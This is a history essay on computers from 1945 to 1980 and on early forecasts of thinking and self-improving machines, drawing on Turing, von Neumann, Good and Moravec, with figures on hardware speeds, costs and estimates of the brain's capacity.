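# Computing limits and early hopes for self-improving machines, 1945 to 1980

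## The first computers and the people who hoped they would think

Between the late 1940s and the 1970s, a number of mathematicians and computer scientists expected machines to match human intelligence within a few decades. Fewer expected those machines to design better machines, which would design better ones in turn, until human intelligence fell far behind. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good called this process an "intelligence explosion". By 1980 neither had happened. The computers of the period were slow, expensive and scarce by later standards, and had little memory. Researchers have disagreed about how much these limits were to blame, and some thought that nobody yet understood intelligence well enough to program it on any machine.

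In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1978), Hans Moravec, who worked on computer vision at Stanford University in the 1970s, wrote that the first modern computers gave Alan Turing and John von Neumann hope that people might soon understand thinking well enough to duplicate it. According to Moravec, many early workers suspected that their machines were much too small, but counted on clever mathematics and better technology to make up the difference. His account of what people thought in the 1950s needs some caution, because he was a child at the time and was making a case for bigger computers in the paper. However, Turing and I. J. Good did both write about how large or how fast a thinking machine would have to be.

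### How a stored-program computer works

The ENIAC, an American machine that went into service in 1946, calculated faster than anything before it. Its operators had to rewire it by hand for every new program, according to the American Philosophical Society's *The first stored program for a computer*. Storing the program in the machine's memory, next to the numbers it worked on, removed the need for rewiring.

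Von Neumann, a Hungarian-born mathematician at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, had come to computing through fluid dynamics. His friend Stanislaw Ulam wrote in a memoir that the equations for shock waves and turbulence defied analysis, and that calculating with actual numbers seemed the best way to get a feeling for them (Ulam (1958), in *John von Neumann 1903-1957*). The memoir is also the source of the word "singularity" in this history. Burks, Goldstine and von Neumann gave the reason for storing instructions and numbers together in their plan for a Princeton machine, *Preliminary discussion of the logical design of an electronic computing instrument*. If instructions are reduced to a numerical code, and the machine can somehow tell an instruction from a number, one memory can hold both. The plan is dated 28 June 1946 in the list of reports on the Institute's *Electronic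 Computer Project* page.

Turing, the British mathematician who had worked out the theory of general-purpose computing machines in the 1930s, by 1950 was at the University of Manchester, which had one of the first working examples. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) compared the computer to a clerk who does sums from a book of rules, with plenty of paper. The computer's store serves as both the paper and the rule book. Its executive unit performs the individual operations, such as adding two numbers. Its control takes the instructions from the store one after another and makes sure the executive unit carries them out in the right order.

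An instruction is a number. In Turing's example, 6809430217, the first four digits and the next four are the addresses of two places in the store. The final 17 is the code for adding the number in place 6809 to the number in place 4302 and putting the result back in 4302. The instruction has ten digits, so it fills one standard packet of the store, just as any other ten-digit number would.

A word is the fixed group of digits that a computer handles at once. Burks and colleagues planned words of 40 binary digits (bits), enough for about twelve decimal places. Many machines that AI researchers later used had 36-bit words.

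Some instructions tell the control to jump to another place in the program, sometimes only if a certain number is zero or negative. With a conditional jump, the computer can run through the same few instructions thousands of times and stop when some condition holds. Turing compared this to a mother who wants her son to call at the cobbler's every morning until her shoes are ready. She can ask him each day, or she can pin up one notice in the hall and tell him to destroy it when he comes home with the shoes. Repeating instructions this way is why a program of a page or two can keep a computer busy for hours, and why speed matters so much.

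Main memory is the part of a computer's storage from which it can fetch any word almost immediately. Burks and colleagues wanted 4,096 words of it, or about 20 kilobytes, which they believed was about ten times what most problems of the day required. Ideally, they wanted unlimited memory with every word available within 5 to 50 microseconds (millionths of a second). That did not seem physically possible, so they proposed a hierarchy: a small fast memory, a larger and slower one on magnetic wire that would feed it in blocks, and a library of more wires kept on a shelf. Later computers kept this arrangement but replaced the wire with tapes and disks. Programs whose data outgrow main memory run slowly because the machine spends much of its time fetching blocks from the slower storage.

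Because instructions are numbers, a program can also do arithmetic on its own instructions. Burks and colleagues wanted this for a routine purpose. A program could substitute a new address into an existing instruction, so that one sequence of steps could work on data in different parts of the memory. A program that rewrites itself for the better is a very long way from one that changes an address, but nothing in the logical design ruled it out.

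Two units measure computer speed. MIPS means millions of instructions per second, so a machine that takes ten microseconds per instruction runs at 0.1 MIPS. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a decimal point, and FLOP/s counts these operations per second. Neither is an exact measure, because designers choose how much work one instruction does. Burks and colleagues noted that a designer could leave multiplication out of the hardware and let the programmer do it with repeated additions. The machine would be simpler and cheaper, but each multiplication would take many instructions. FLOP/s suits physics and engineering, where the work is mostly arithmetic. MIPS is a better guide for programs that play checkers or prove theorems, because they spend most of their time moving and comparing symbols.

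Turing drew a larger conclusion from the design. Any digital computer with enough storage and speed can mimic any other machine that moves in definite steps from one state to another, so he called computers universal. Speed aside, nobody needs to build a new kind of machine for each new kind of task. He therefore replaced the question of whether machines can think with a narrower one: could a particular computer, given adequate storage, a suitable increase in speed and an appropriate program, answer typed questions so well that the questioner would mistake it for a human being? He called this test the "imitation game". Much of the later dispute about what held the machines back was over whether they lacked storage, speed or the right program.

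### Imitating the brain, or programming the task

Good had worked with Turing on codebreaking during the war. In December 1958, while employed by Britain's Royal Naval Scientific Service, he gave a lecture at IBM's research laboratory in New York State. IBM printed it the next June as *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959). He distinguished two approaches to building an intelligent machine. One is to imitate the physiology of the brain to some extent. The other is to analyse the activities that people call intelligent and reproduce them on any machine, most conveniently by programming a general-purpose computer.

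Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, wanted to build a machine that would form concepts from examples instead of being given definitions, even where its builders had no clear idea of what set one class of pictures apart from another. He illustrated the difference with a machine that looks at a grid of light-sensitive points and has to tell squares from circles. In this case a programmer can write down exactly what counts as a square on the grid, and an ordinary computer can check each picture against that definition.

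Rosenblatt's "perceptron" was a network of artificial units modeled on the neuron, or nerve cell. In Good's simplified account, a neuron receives stimulating and inhibiting signals from many others. It fires if the stimulating signals exceed the inhibiting ones by more than a certain threshold, and it then cannot fire again for about a thousandth of a second. In the perceptron, random connections ran from the grid of sensory points to a layer of association units. A unit with *x* active stimulating connections and *y* active inhibiting ones had an input of *x* − *y* and an output of (*x* − *y*)*v*, where *v* was a "value" specific to that unit. The outputs went to response units, which gave the machine's answer. The machine learned only through changes in *v*. During training, the experimenter chose which response unit sent back a reinforcing signal. The signal raised *v* in the association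 units feeding that response unit, so that they counted for more the next time.

Good thought this was reasonable to attempt. He pointed out that one might copy the structure of the brain without understanding it, and that a large enough random network would contain every smaller network anyone could need, so less would have to be designed. He was much less impressed by the results so far. Rosenblatt seemed to have withdrawn his mathematical theorems, and Good could find no proper report of the experiments. A perceptron could apparently tell shapes on the left of the grid from shapes on the right, and was rumoured to tell squares from circles. If it could, he suspected this was simply because, after a great many examples, each new square would cover much the same area as some square the machine had already been shown. He listed the well-chosen name and the publicity that went with it, including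 a $100,000 grant, among Rosenblatt's main contributions.

He also argued that a large part of the brain is probably at work at any one moment, whereas the general-purpose computers of 1958 did essentially one thing after another. Simulating a network on such a computer means working through the units in turn, so the amount of computation grows with every unit and every connection.

Most of the research went into programs. At IBM, Arthur Samuel wrote a program that played checkers and improved with practice. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, of the RAND Corporation in California and the Carnegie Institute of Technology in Pittsburgh, wrote programs that proved theorems in logic. John McCarthy gave the field its name, artificial intelligence, in the mid-1950s, and in 1963 he founded the AI project at Stanford where Moravec later worked. Marvin Minsky, who had started with artificial neurons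 as a student, became a leading figure in AI at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where much of the work went into programs that reasoned with symbols.

Good (1962) gave an example of what such programs could do. One had to prove that the base angles of an isosceles triangle AOB, with OA equal to OB, are equal. It compared the triangle with its mirror image BOA, found that the sides matched, and concluded that the angles matched too. Good considered some of the machine proofs better than any the programmers would have thought of, although Pappus of Alexandria had found this one in antiquity. He conceded that the programs had not yet produced much really original thought, but he believed the work was speeding up through better computers and better programming techniques, "especially the latter".

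In the 1959 lecture, he guessed that efficient intelligent machines would combine the two approaches, joining a general-purpose computer to networks with partly random connections. The computer would handle the parts of thinking that people had fully analysed, and the networks would handle the rest. He likened this division to the one between the conscious and the unconscious mind.

### Where the word "singularity" comes from

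Good and his contemporaries did not use "singularity" in its current sense. In mathematics, a singularity is a point where an equation runs off towards infinity and stops giving meaningful results, according to the SF Encyclopedia's *Singularity* entry. The wider sense is usually traced to the memoir Ulam published in 1958, the year after von Neumann died. Ulam recalled a conversation with von Neumann about the ever faster progress of technology and the changes in human life, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race" beyond which human affairs as people knew them could not continue.

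This is thin evidence for a belief in thinking machines. The passage paraphrases a conversation from memory, without dating it or mentioning computers. Ulam told Robert Oppenheimer, the director of the Institute for Advanced Study, that he had written the first draft "in haste" to meet a deadline (Ulam (1957), a letter of 30 December), though he still expected to make changes. "Essential singularity" is a technical term. Near such a point, a mathematical function comes as close as one likes to every possible value, which would suggest unpredictability more than endless growth. We cannot tell from a paraphrase whether von Neumann meant this, or even whether the phrase was his.

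The modern meaning comes from Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction. In an interview quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry, he remembered first using the term "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982. He put it into print in *Omni* magazine in January 1983, with a comparison to the centre of a black hole. Once people created intelligences greater than their own, he wrote, the world would pass beyond their understanding. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a paper for a NASA symposium, set out the idea in full and discussed earlier thinkers who had anticipated it. Vinge quoted Good on the intelligence explosion and said Good had caught the essence of the matter. He also quoted Ulam, but he thought von Neumann had been speaking of normal technical progress, whereas Vinge considered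 superhuman intelligence essential to the singularity.

The word "Singularitarian" came later still. According to LessWrong's *Singularitarianism* entry, Mark Plus coined it and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, gave it a stricter meaning. In *The Singularitarian Principles*, Yudkowsky uses it for a person who thinks creating greater-than-human intelligence is desirable and works towards it. Other writers have since used it for anyone who predicts a singularity.

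A proto-singularitarian, as the term is used here, is someone who before 1980 expected machines to overtake human intelligence and keep improving, when "the singularity" was not yet a named idea. The label is modern, none of these people used it, and it doesn't imply that they wanted this to happen. Good fits it best, and Moravec fits it by 1978. Turing and von Neumann are closer to borderline. A timeline by lukeprog (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, quotes Turing in 1951 on machines that would soon outstrip human powers, and von Neumann in 1949 on automata that build more complex automata in a process that could become "explosive".

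Many early AI researchers expected machines to match human intelligence but did not also expect those machines to improve themselves. A history by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (2016) found that some of them, though not all, thought human-level machines might take just a couple of decades. Even clever people could miss the connection between human-level machines and self-improvement. The British scientist B. V. Bowden, for example, said on television in August 1962 that there was no point in building a machine with the intelligence of a man, since it was easier to make human brains by the usual method. His remark is cited in Good (1966), the paper on the intelligence explosion that other bibliographies date to 1965.

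## How fast, how large and how dear computers were, 1950 to 1980

When Bowden made his remark in 1962, the IBM 7090 was one of the fastest computers on the market. It cost at least $2.9 million and did about 208,000 additions a second. Ten years later, a well-equipped AI laboratory had a computer about five times as fast at about a sixth of the price, but everyone in the laboratory shared it. Physicists and engineers had much faster machines.

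| Machine | In use from | Speed | Main memory, in bits | Price when new | Use in AI research |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM 704 | mid-1950s | 42,000 additions a second, or 12,000 on numbers with a decimal point | up to 1.2 million | from $2.0 million | some, on shared machines |
| IBM 7090 | 1959 | 208,000 additions a second, or 68,000 on numbers with a decimal point | up to 1.2 million | from $2.9 million | some, on shared machines |
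| PDP-10 (KA10) | late 1960s | about 1 MIPS | 9.4 million | about $500,000 | the standard machine |
| CDC 7600 | 1969 | about 20 times the KA10 | about 40 million | around $10 million | little |
| PDP-10 (KL10) | mid-1970s | about 5 times the KA10 | about 10 million | – | took over from the KA10 |
| Cray-1 | 1976 | about 100 times the KA10 | under 100 million | around $10 million | little |

The speeds of the two IBM machines are IBM's own figures, and those for the KA10 are round numbers from Moravec. The speeds and memory sizes of the other three machines come from a chart in Moravec's 1978 paper that shows each machine as a single mark on logarithmic scales, so they could be wrong by a factor of two.

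Two computers from 1964 were predecessors of machines in the table. Control Data's 6600 was the fastest computer in the world until the company brought out the 7600. Digital Equipment Corporation's PDP-6 had the same 36-bit word as its successor, the PDP-10. Digital sold only about two dozen PDP-6s, but the AI laboratories at MIT and Stanford each had one.

### What two million dollars bought

The IBM 704 weighed over 30,000 pounds, and 123 customers bought or rented one, according to the Computer History Museum's *IBM 704 Electronic Data Processing System*. In *IBM 704 Data Processing System* (1961), the US Army's Ballistic Research Laboratories listed the central processor at $523,800 and the largest main memory, which held 32,768 words, at $1,040,000.

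That memory stored each bit in a magnetic core, a tiny ring that the machine could magnetise in either direction. It had about 1.2 million cores, so each bit cost about 88 cents. Many owners had less memory. Ohio State University had 4,096 words, the number that Burks and colleagues had wanted for the Princeton machine in 1946. Fetching a word from the magnetic drum, the 704's slower storage, took about 12,000 microseconds, enough time for 500 additions, compared with 12 microseconds from core memory.

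The 7090 used transistors instead of vacuum tubes, which cut the power and air conditioning it needed by as much as 70 percent, according to IBM's *7090 Data Processing System* (1959). It was seven and a half times as fast as the 704, according to the IT History Society's *IBM 7090 Data Processing System*, but the gain varied with the work. By IBM's timings, the 7090 added whole numbers five times as fast and multiplied them more than eight times as fast, so a program that compared symbols sped up less than one that calculated missile trajectories.

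Maximum memory did not grow between the two. The 7090 still took at most 32,768 words of 36 bits, according to IBM's reference manual, because an instruction had room for only a 15-bit address. The PDP-10 had 18-bit addresses and could reach eight times as many words. This may have mattered as much as the extra speed for AI programs, which had to keep many symbols and partly explored possibilities in memory.

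### Batch processing and time-sharing

A typical 704 rented for $44,000 a month or more. The basic rate in the US Air Force's contract covered 176 hours a month, so an hour cost about $250. At that price, no computer centre could let the machine stand idle while a programmer read a printout and thought about what to do next.

Even loading a program wasted time. The 704's card reader read at most 250 punched cards a minute, and the processor could have done 10,000 additions between cards. Computer centres therefore used separate equipment to copy the cards onto magnetic tape, which the computer could read much faster. IBM also gave the 7090 "data channels", small control units that moved data between the tapes and the memory while the processor kept calculating.

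Batch processing suited this equipment. A programmer punched a program on cards and handed them to an operator, who put the program in a queue with other people's. The computer ran the programs one after another, and the programmer eventually collected a printout. On machines such as the 7090 the process took hours to days, according to the Computer History Museum's *IBM 7090 Data Processing System*. If a mispunched card stopped the program in its first second, the programmer corrected the card and joined the queue again.

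The wait was a nuisance for payroll and trajectory calculations, where people ran the same program many times. It did more harm in AI research, where nobody knew in advance what a program would do and each result suggested the next change. A researcher who got one result a day could try about 250 changes in a working year, including those that only fixed mistakes.

The remedy was time-sharing, in which each user sat at a terminal and the computer worked on one user's program for a fraction of a second, then on the next user's, and so on. Because people spent most of their time reading, typing and thinking, the computer could serve other users meanwhile and answer short requests almost at once. The Computer History Wiki's *IBM 7090* lists CTSS, the Compatible Time-Sharing System that MIT developed in the early 1960s, among the operating systems for that machine.

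Time-sharing shortened the wait for small jobs, but it did not make the computer faster, and switching between programs took up some of the machine's time. With ten busy users, a calculation that needed an hour of the whole machine took at least ten hours. Time-sharing was therefore much better suited to researchers who were writing and correcting programs than to those whose finished programs needed a great deal of computing.

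### One researcher's share of a PDP-10

Moravec worked out in 1976 how much of a KA10 was left for one researcher. He measured a machine by how many different states it could reach, on the ground that things which compute a great deal change in complicated and unexpected ways, whereas a stationary rock is entirely predictable. He called the measure compute power. Suppose that a machine can go from its present state to any of *N* next states, all equally likely, and that the change takes *t* seconds. Then

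compute power = log₂(*N*) / *t*

in bits per second. A machine that can only ever do one particular thing next has *N* = 1, and the logarithm of 1 is zero, so it has no compute power however fast it runs. When some next states are likelier than others, a longer formula gives a lower result, so the short one sets an upper limit.

In *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence*, Moravec (1976) starts the calculation from a single KA10 instruction, which takes roughly a microsecond. The instruction can be one of 2⁵ kinds, use any of 2⁴ accumulators (the fast registers in which the processor does its arithmetic) and refer to any of 2¹⁸ words of memory. Multiplying these gives 2²⁷ possibilities, most of which leave the machine in a different state. One instruction is therefore worth 27 bits, and a million instructions in a second are worth 27 million bits.

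A program cannot keep this up, because many sequences of instructions end in the same state. Adding 1 to word A and then 1 to word B has the same result as doing it the other way round. Two such instructions have two possible orders, three have six, and a million have 1,000,000! (the product of all the whole numbers up to a million). If the order never mattered, the number of states that the machine could reach in a second would be smaller by that factor. The base-2 logarithm of 1,000,000! is about 18.5 million, and dividing a number means subtracting its logarithm, so the compute power drops to

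27 million − 18.5 million = 8.5 million bits per second.

This correction is too large because the order of instructions often matters. The true value is between 8.5 and 27 million. This uncertainty of about a factor of three matters little to Moravec's comparison, since he put the brain about a million times higher than the KA10.

Memory size sets another limit. The KA10 had 2¹⁸ words of 36 bits, or 9.4 million bits. At 8.5 million bits per second, the machine would run through that in 1.1 seconds, and after that it would only reach states that it could have reached sooner by another route. Disks can supply fresh data, but the gain was small. In *Intelligent Machines*, Moravec (1977) put the rate of the disk channel on Stanford's KA10 at 6.4 million bits per second. Writing to the disk took up about half of that, the channel was often idle, and every transfer used memory cycles that the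 processor might have needed. He estimated the net gain at less than a million bits per second, or about 10 percent.

He concluded that the computer at a typical major AI centre had a compute power of at most 10⁷ bits per second. Then he subtracted what the researcher lost on the way to using it:

| What the researcher has | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| The whole machine, with the most efficient code possible | 10⁷ |
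| A time-shared part of it | 10⁶ |
| The same part, with a program in a high-level language | 10⁵ |
| The same part, with an interpreted program | 10⁴ |

Time-sharing slowed each user's programs by a factor of ten, as one would expect with about ten people working at once. The slowdown varied with the number of users, so anyone who came in at three in the morning and found nobody else logged in could have the whole machine.

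The next factor of ten comes from programming languages. In a high-level language, a programmer writes statements that look something like algebra, and a program called a compiler translates them into machine instructions before they run. The compiler uses much the same sequence of instructions for every statement of a given kind. An expert writing the instructions by hand would notice when a number was already in the right register and leave out the steps that fetched it again. Moravec included this in his measure by arguing that compiled instructions are far more predictable, so the machine reaches fewer different states in the same time.

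An interpreter slows a program by another factor of ten because it decodes each step as the program runs instead of translating the program in advance. Most of the machine's instructions go into reading the step, identifying the operation and finding the data, and this overhead is nearly the same at every step. AI programs were usually written in Lisp, the language McCarthy designed for working with symbols, and were often interpreted. Moravec thought a task in interpreted Lisp would need 10 to 100 times as many PDP-10s as the same task in machine language.

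After all three losses, the researcher had a thousandth of the machine's compute power. On Moravec's chart a pocket calculator has a little under 1,000 bits per second, so someone running interpreted Lisp on a busy afternoon had the compute power of ten or twenty pocket calculators. The comparison somewhat understates the PDP-10, since no number of pocket calculators could hold a Lisp program in memory. Compute power measures variety, but not whether that variety was useful.

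Researchers accepted the last two losses deliberately. A good Lisp program was much easier to write than an efficient one in machine language, and researchers who didn't yet know which method worked had little reason to spend months making one of them fast. A slow program was often more useful than a fast one that might be ready months later. As a result, AI researchers, who needed a great deal of computing, used what they had very inefficiently.

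### Who had the machines

BRL's *Analysis and Trends* (1961) reported that manufacturers had already produced several thousand large computers and had orders for thousands more. Hardly any were installed for research on machine intelligence. BRL listed about 65 installations of the IBM 704, though some earlier users had probably switched to newer models by then. Most belonged to the armed forces, aircraft and missile companies, oil companies and government laboratories. Only four served a university campus: Ohio State, Michigan, Berkeley, and the Texas Engineering Experiment Station at College Station.

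Some early AI researchers worked at places on the list. RAND, where Newell worked, had a 704 for orbits, war games and logistics. The Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, where Rosenblatt worked, had one for simulating military systems. The Digital Computer Newsletter (1958), from the US Office of Naval Research, reported that a 704 was simulating the perceptron by the slow unit-by-unit procedure that Good described later that year. It added that the 704 "could not possibly rival the perceptron in speed".

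An AI project could not have afforded its own IBM 704. In 1959 the Knolls Atomic Power Laboratory, which designed nuclear reactors, was paying $80,000 to $90,000 a month to run a 704 for several shifts a day, according to a sales proposal from IBM (1959). Rosenblatt's $100,000 grant would have paid for a little over a month of that use. AI researchers ran their programs in the time left over from trajectory calculations.

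By the 1970s the main AI laboratories in the United States, including those at MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon University, had their own PDP-10s. According to Moravec, the PDP-10 became the standard machine for AI partly because Digital had designed it with time-sharing and unusual programming languages in mind. It was no longer a large computer, though. In 1978 the biggest scientific machines were about 100 times as fast as a KA10 and sold for around $10 million, about 20 times its original price. They gave buyers who could afford them about five times as much speed per dollar.

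Moravec complained that AI research had settled on computers less powerful than it needed. One exception was Northwestern University's chess program, which won the Minnesota Open in 1977. It ran on a Control Data machine about 20 times as fast as the computers used for chess before.

Moravec described his experiments on a PDP-10, where he was writing a program to steer a vehicle round obstacles using a television camera. The program was written efficiently and calculated only what it needed to, so Lisp was not what slowed it down, but it still took several minutes to process each picture. He often had to run through tens of pictures to tell whether a change had made the program better or worse. At five minutes a picture, thirty pictures take two and a half hours, so he could test perhaps three changes in a working day.

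He had many ideas for improving the program that he could not reasonably try, because they would have slowed it down by a factor of 10 or 100 and a test would have taken days or weeks. Some needed hardly any programming, such as taking pictures more often than every two feet, which he thought was almost certain to help. This is one person's account, from a field that needed unusually large amounts of computing, but the same arithmetic would apply to anyone whose program ran for hours. Slow machines limited both what programs could do and how quickly researchers found out which ideas were wrong.

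### How prices fell

Moravec collected prices to show where computing was heading. A transistor cost $100 in 1951, $10 in 1957 and $1 in 1960. By 1965 manufacturers were putting many transistors on one piece of silicon, called an integrated circuit, and each transistor cost about 8 cents. In the $5 pocket calculators of 1976, a transistor cost about a twentieth of a cent. Moravec summed this up as a tenfold improvement every five years, including gains in speed and reliability. Prices alone fell slightly faster than that, by a factor of 1,250 from 1951 to 1965, or a factor of ten every four and a half years.

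The best-known description of this trend comes from Gordon Moore, then at Fairchild Semiconductor in California. In 1965 he observed that the number of components per chip that gave the lowest cost per component had been doubling every year. He expected the doubling to continue for ten years, bringing the number to about 65,000 by 1975. In 1975 Moore, who had since co-founded Intel, revised the rate to a doubling every two years. "Moore's law" usually means the later version.

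The two versions differ greatly over a decade, since doubling every year multiplies the number by about 1,000 and doubling every two years by only 32. Moravec's factor of ten every five years falls between them, at 100 in ten years, or a doubling every year and a half. Moore, however, counted the components on a chip, while Moravec followed the price of a single switch.

Moravec thought that prices would fall faster. When a component becomes cheap enough for a mass market, he argued, competition and large-scale production can cut its price by a factor of 100 in five years. He gave transistor radios and pocket calculators as examples, and expected the same for processors between 1976 and 1981. This assumption is part of his forecast that human equivalence would be affordable within ten years. His own list of prices doesn't quite support that rate, since a simple calculator fell from $200 in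 1970 to $5 in 1976, a factor of 40 in six years.

Computers fell in price more slowly than transistors. Moravec's examples of small computers are the IBM 1620 at $100,000 in 1962, the PDP-8 at $10,000 in 1968 and the PDP-11 at $1,000 in 1974, a tenfold drop every six years. The largest machines became more expensive, from $2 million for a 704 to around $10 million in the late 1970s, but their speed increased far more than their price. The price per addition per second fell from about $48 on a 704 to $14 on a 7090 and 50 cents on a KA10.

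The price of memory fell the most. The KA10's 9.4 million bits would have cost over $8 million at the 704's price of 88 cents a bit. By 1975, according to Moravec, memory chips cost a tenth of a cent per bit, so the same amount would have cost about $9,400. By 1978, computers could easily hold programs that had been too large for any computer in 1958.

Older machines lost value. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a government electricity company, bought its IBM 704 in June 1960 for $1.21 million, when the same system had cost $1.75 million new. A laboratory that spent its whole budget on a computer could probably have bought several times as much computing power for the same money a few years later.

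By 1976 the cheapest processors were such good value that Moravec wanted to replace the big shared computer with many small ones. Digital's LSI-11, a 16-bit computer with 4,096 words of memory, sold for under $500 in large quantities, and another 32,768 words cost $500. Moravec considered the expanded machine only somewhat less powerful than a KA10, which had cost half a million dollars. He overrated the LSI-11, which even with the extra words had only about a sixteenth of the KA10's memory. A million dollars would have bought a thousand of the expanded machines, but someone would still have had to connect them and work out how to divide one program among them.

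Modern AI depends on processors that divide work in this way. In 2022 Nvidia announced the H100, an AI chip it has since surpassed, and rated it at about 60 trillion operations a second on 32-bit floating-point numbers. The H100's 80 gigabytes of memory are over 500,000 times as much as the 7090's, and the difference in speed is far greater. A 7090 doing nothing but floating-point additions would need about 28 years to do as many operations as an H100 can do in one second, although the H100 only reaches this rate when a program keeps thousands of its arithmetic units busy at once.

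## How much computing a mind was thought to need

To judge whether a 7090 or a PDP-10 was too small to think, people needed an estimate of how much computing a brain does. Nobody could measure that, so those who wanted a figure multiplied the number of nerve cells by a guess at how much each one could store or how often it could fire. The results differed by factors of thousands or millions, partly because biologists knew little about how the brain works and partly because people were counting different things.

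### Turing's bits and von Neumann's components

Turing compared brains and computers by how much they could store. In a 1947 lecture, he estimated the human brain's memory at about 10 billion (10¹⁰) bits, according to *The Imitation Game*, a chapter of an online history of AI. The ACE, a computer he had designed for Britain's National Physical Laboratory, was to have about 200,000 bits, which he thought comparable to the memory of a minnow.

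Turing (1950) reported that estimates of the brain's storage capacity ran from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ bits, and he favoured the lower ones. He believed that people use only a very small part of it for the higher kinds of thinking and most of it to keep visual impressions. He would be surprised if a machine needed more than 10⁹ bits to play the imitation game well, at least against a blind questioner. He noted that the eleventh edition of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* holds about twice that. He derived none of these figures, so they are better read as informed guesses.

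Turing thought that the machines were probably fast enough already. The parts of a computer that correspond to nerve cells worked about a thousand times as fast as nerve cells do, and he expected this margin to cover any losses of speed. But nerve cells all work at once, and a computer that had to process 10¹⁰ of them one at a time would be ten million times slower than the brain, despite its faster parts. This doesn't refute Turing, who did not mean to simulate the brain cell by cell, but it does mean that the speed of a single part is a poor guide to whether the whole machine is fast enough.

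If storage and speed were no obstacle, the problem was mainly one of programming. Turing wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, and he reckoned that sixty people working steadily for fifty years might finish the job if they threw nothing away. That comes to about 1.1 billion digits, close to his figure of 10⁹. He wanted a quicker method, and suggested writing a program that simulated a child's mind and then educating it.

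In *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, a 1948 lecture, von Neumann estimated that the central nervous system had about 10¹⁰ neurons, while the machines built by then had between a thousand and a million parts. He returned to the comparison in *The Computer and the Brain*, which he wrote for a series of lectures at Yale in 1956. Illness kept him from delivering them, and his unfinished manuscript came out in May 1958, after his death, according to *Von Neumann Silliman lectures*, a page in the University of St Andrews' history of mathematics archive.

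By the time he wrote the manuscript, a large computer had 3,000 to 30,000 active components, the tubes or transistors that do the switching. They switched 10,000 to 100,000 times as fast as neurons, but the brain had 300,000 to 3 million times as many components. Dividing the brain's advantage in number by the computer's advantage in speed puts the brain ahead by a factor of only 3 to 300. This estimate is far too favorable to the computers because it assumes that every component is switching all the time, when most are idle at any moment in a machine that carries out one instruction after another.

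Von Neumann was more interested in what the slowness of neurons implies about how the brain is organised. A program that runs for an hour on a KA10 carries out about 3.6 billion instructions. At a thousand steps a second, roughly a neuron's top speed, the same program would take six weeks. People recognise a face in well under a second, which leaves time for a few hundred steps in a row, so the brain must do many things at once. *Von Neumann on the brain* (2015), an essay on the blog Understanding Society, treats the book's more fundamental result as the finding that the brain may have all the power of a universal computer but has an architecture quite unlike that of the machines von Neumann helped to design.

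He also made an estimate of memory, which is far higher than any of Turing's. He supposed that each of the 10¹⁰ nerve cells takes in about 14 bits a second, that a life of sixty years lasts about 2 × 10⁹ seconds, and that the brain never truly forgets anything:

10¹⁰ × 14 × 2 × 10⁹ = 2.8 × 10²⁰ bits.

This estimate is 280,000 times the top of Turing's range. The multiplication is correct, but it gives the amount of information that reaches the brain in a lifetime, which equals the brain's memory only if nothing is lost or summarised. Good later argued that people do summarise, remembering what a conversation meant but seldom how it was worded, because the meaning takes up less room.

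### Good's ten-dollar neurons

Good converted neurons into a dollar cost. His first figure, in the 1959 report, was $100 million for a machine. Open Philanthropy quotes his 1962 estimate as 10^(8.7 ± 1.0) dollars, which is about $500 million, with a range of about $50 million to $5 billion.

In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good explained that the cost was as high as $500 million because the cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, has some 10 billion neurons, each with perhaps a hundred dendrites (the branches that receive signals). That comes to five cents a neuron. He then wondered whether he had overestimated, since electronic components would soon work about a million times as fast as neurons, and one component might do the work of many neurons by handling each in turn.

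By 1965 Good's price had gone up two hundredfold. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* was about a machine that could far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. He thought that $100 billion might pay for simulating every neuron of a brain, and of a whole man, at $10 per artificial neuron. This implies 10 billion neurons, which covers the rest of the nervous system as well as the cortex, which he now put at about five billion. Modern counts are much higher, at about 86 billion neurons for the whole brain, of which about 16 billion are in the cortex. At Good's price, simulating 86 billion neurons would cost $860 billion.

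Good did not explain his figure of ten dollars for an artificial neuron. At the prices Moravec collected, ten dollars in 1965 bought about 125 transistors on integrated circuits. That might be enough for a unit that adds up a few signals and compares the total with a threshold, but not for the thousands of separately adjustable connections that Good then thought each neuron had. The artificial neuron he had in mind was either much simpler than a real one or much cheaper than anything on sale.

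The neurons would have cost about $100 billion, roughly four times the cost of the Apollo programme, and nobody was going to pay that much. I. J. Good measured large sums in "keynes", after an estimate that the economist J. M. Keynes had been worth at least £100,000 million to the world. Good doubted that anyone would put up more than a thousandth of a keynes, or £100 million, and thought that even this might be hard to raise without first building the machine. That was about $280 million at the exchange rate of the time, or 1/350 of the cost of the neurons.

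Good argued more carefully about the machine's design than about its price. He expected large computers to reach a billion pulses a second by 1980. A neuron produces at most a thousand, so the computer would be a million times as fast. Good still thought it fairly probable that the machine would have to be "ultraparallel", with very many parts working at the same time, as neurons do. He did not do the calculation, but it can be done from his figures. If updating a neuron takes one operation, the computer can keep up with a million neurons, and five billion neurons are 5,000 times too many. Each neuron also has thousands of synapses, the junctions where it receives signals from others. With one operation for each of a thousand synapses, the computer is five million times too slow. A speaker at a conference had told Good that each neuron had 300,000 synapses, which would make the shortfall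 even larger.

Good had a separate argument about memory. He estimated that nobody can learn more than ten million statements in a lifetime. At a few hundred bits each, these would fill a few billion bits, close to Turing's figure, and Good believed a machine could already store that much easily. The hard part was finding the right statement at the right moment. Human recall seemed to him close to magic, and he thought a machine would probably need to search its whole memory in parallel to match it.

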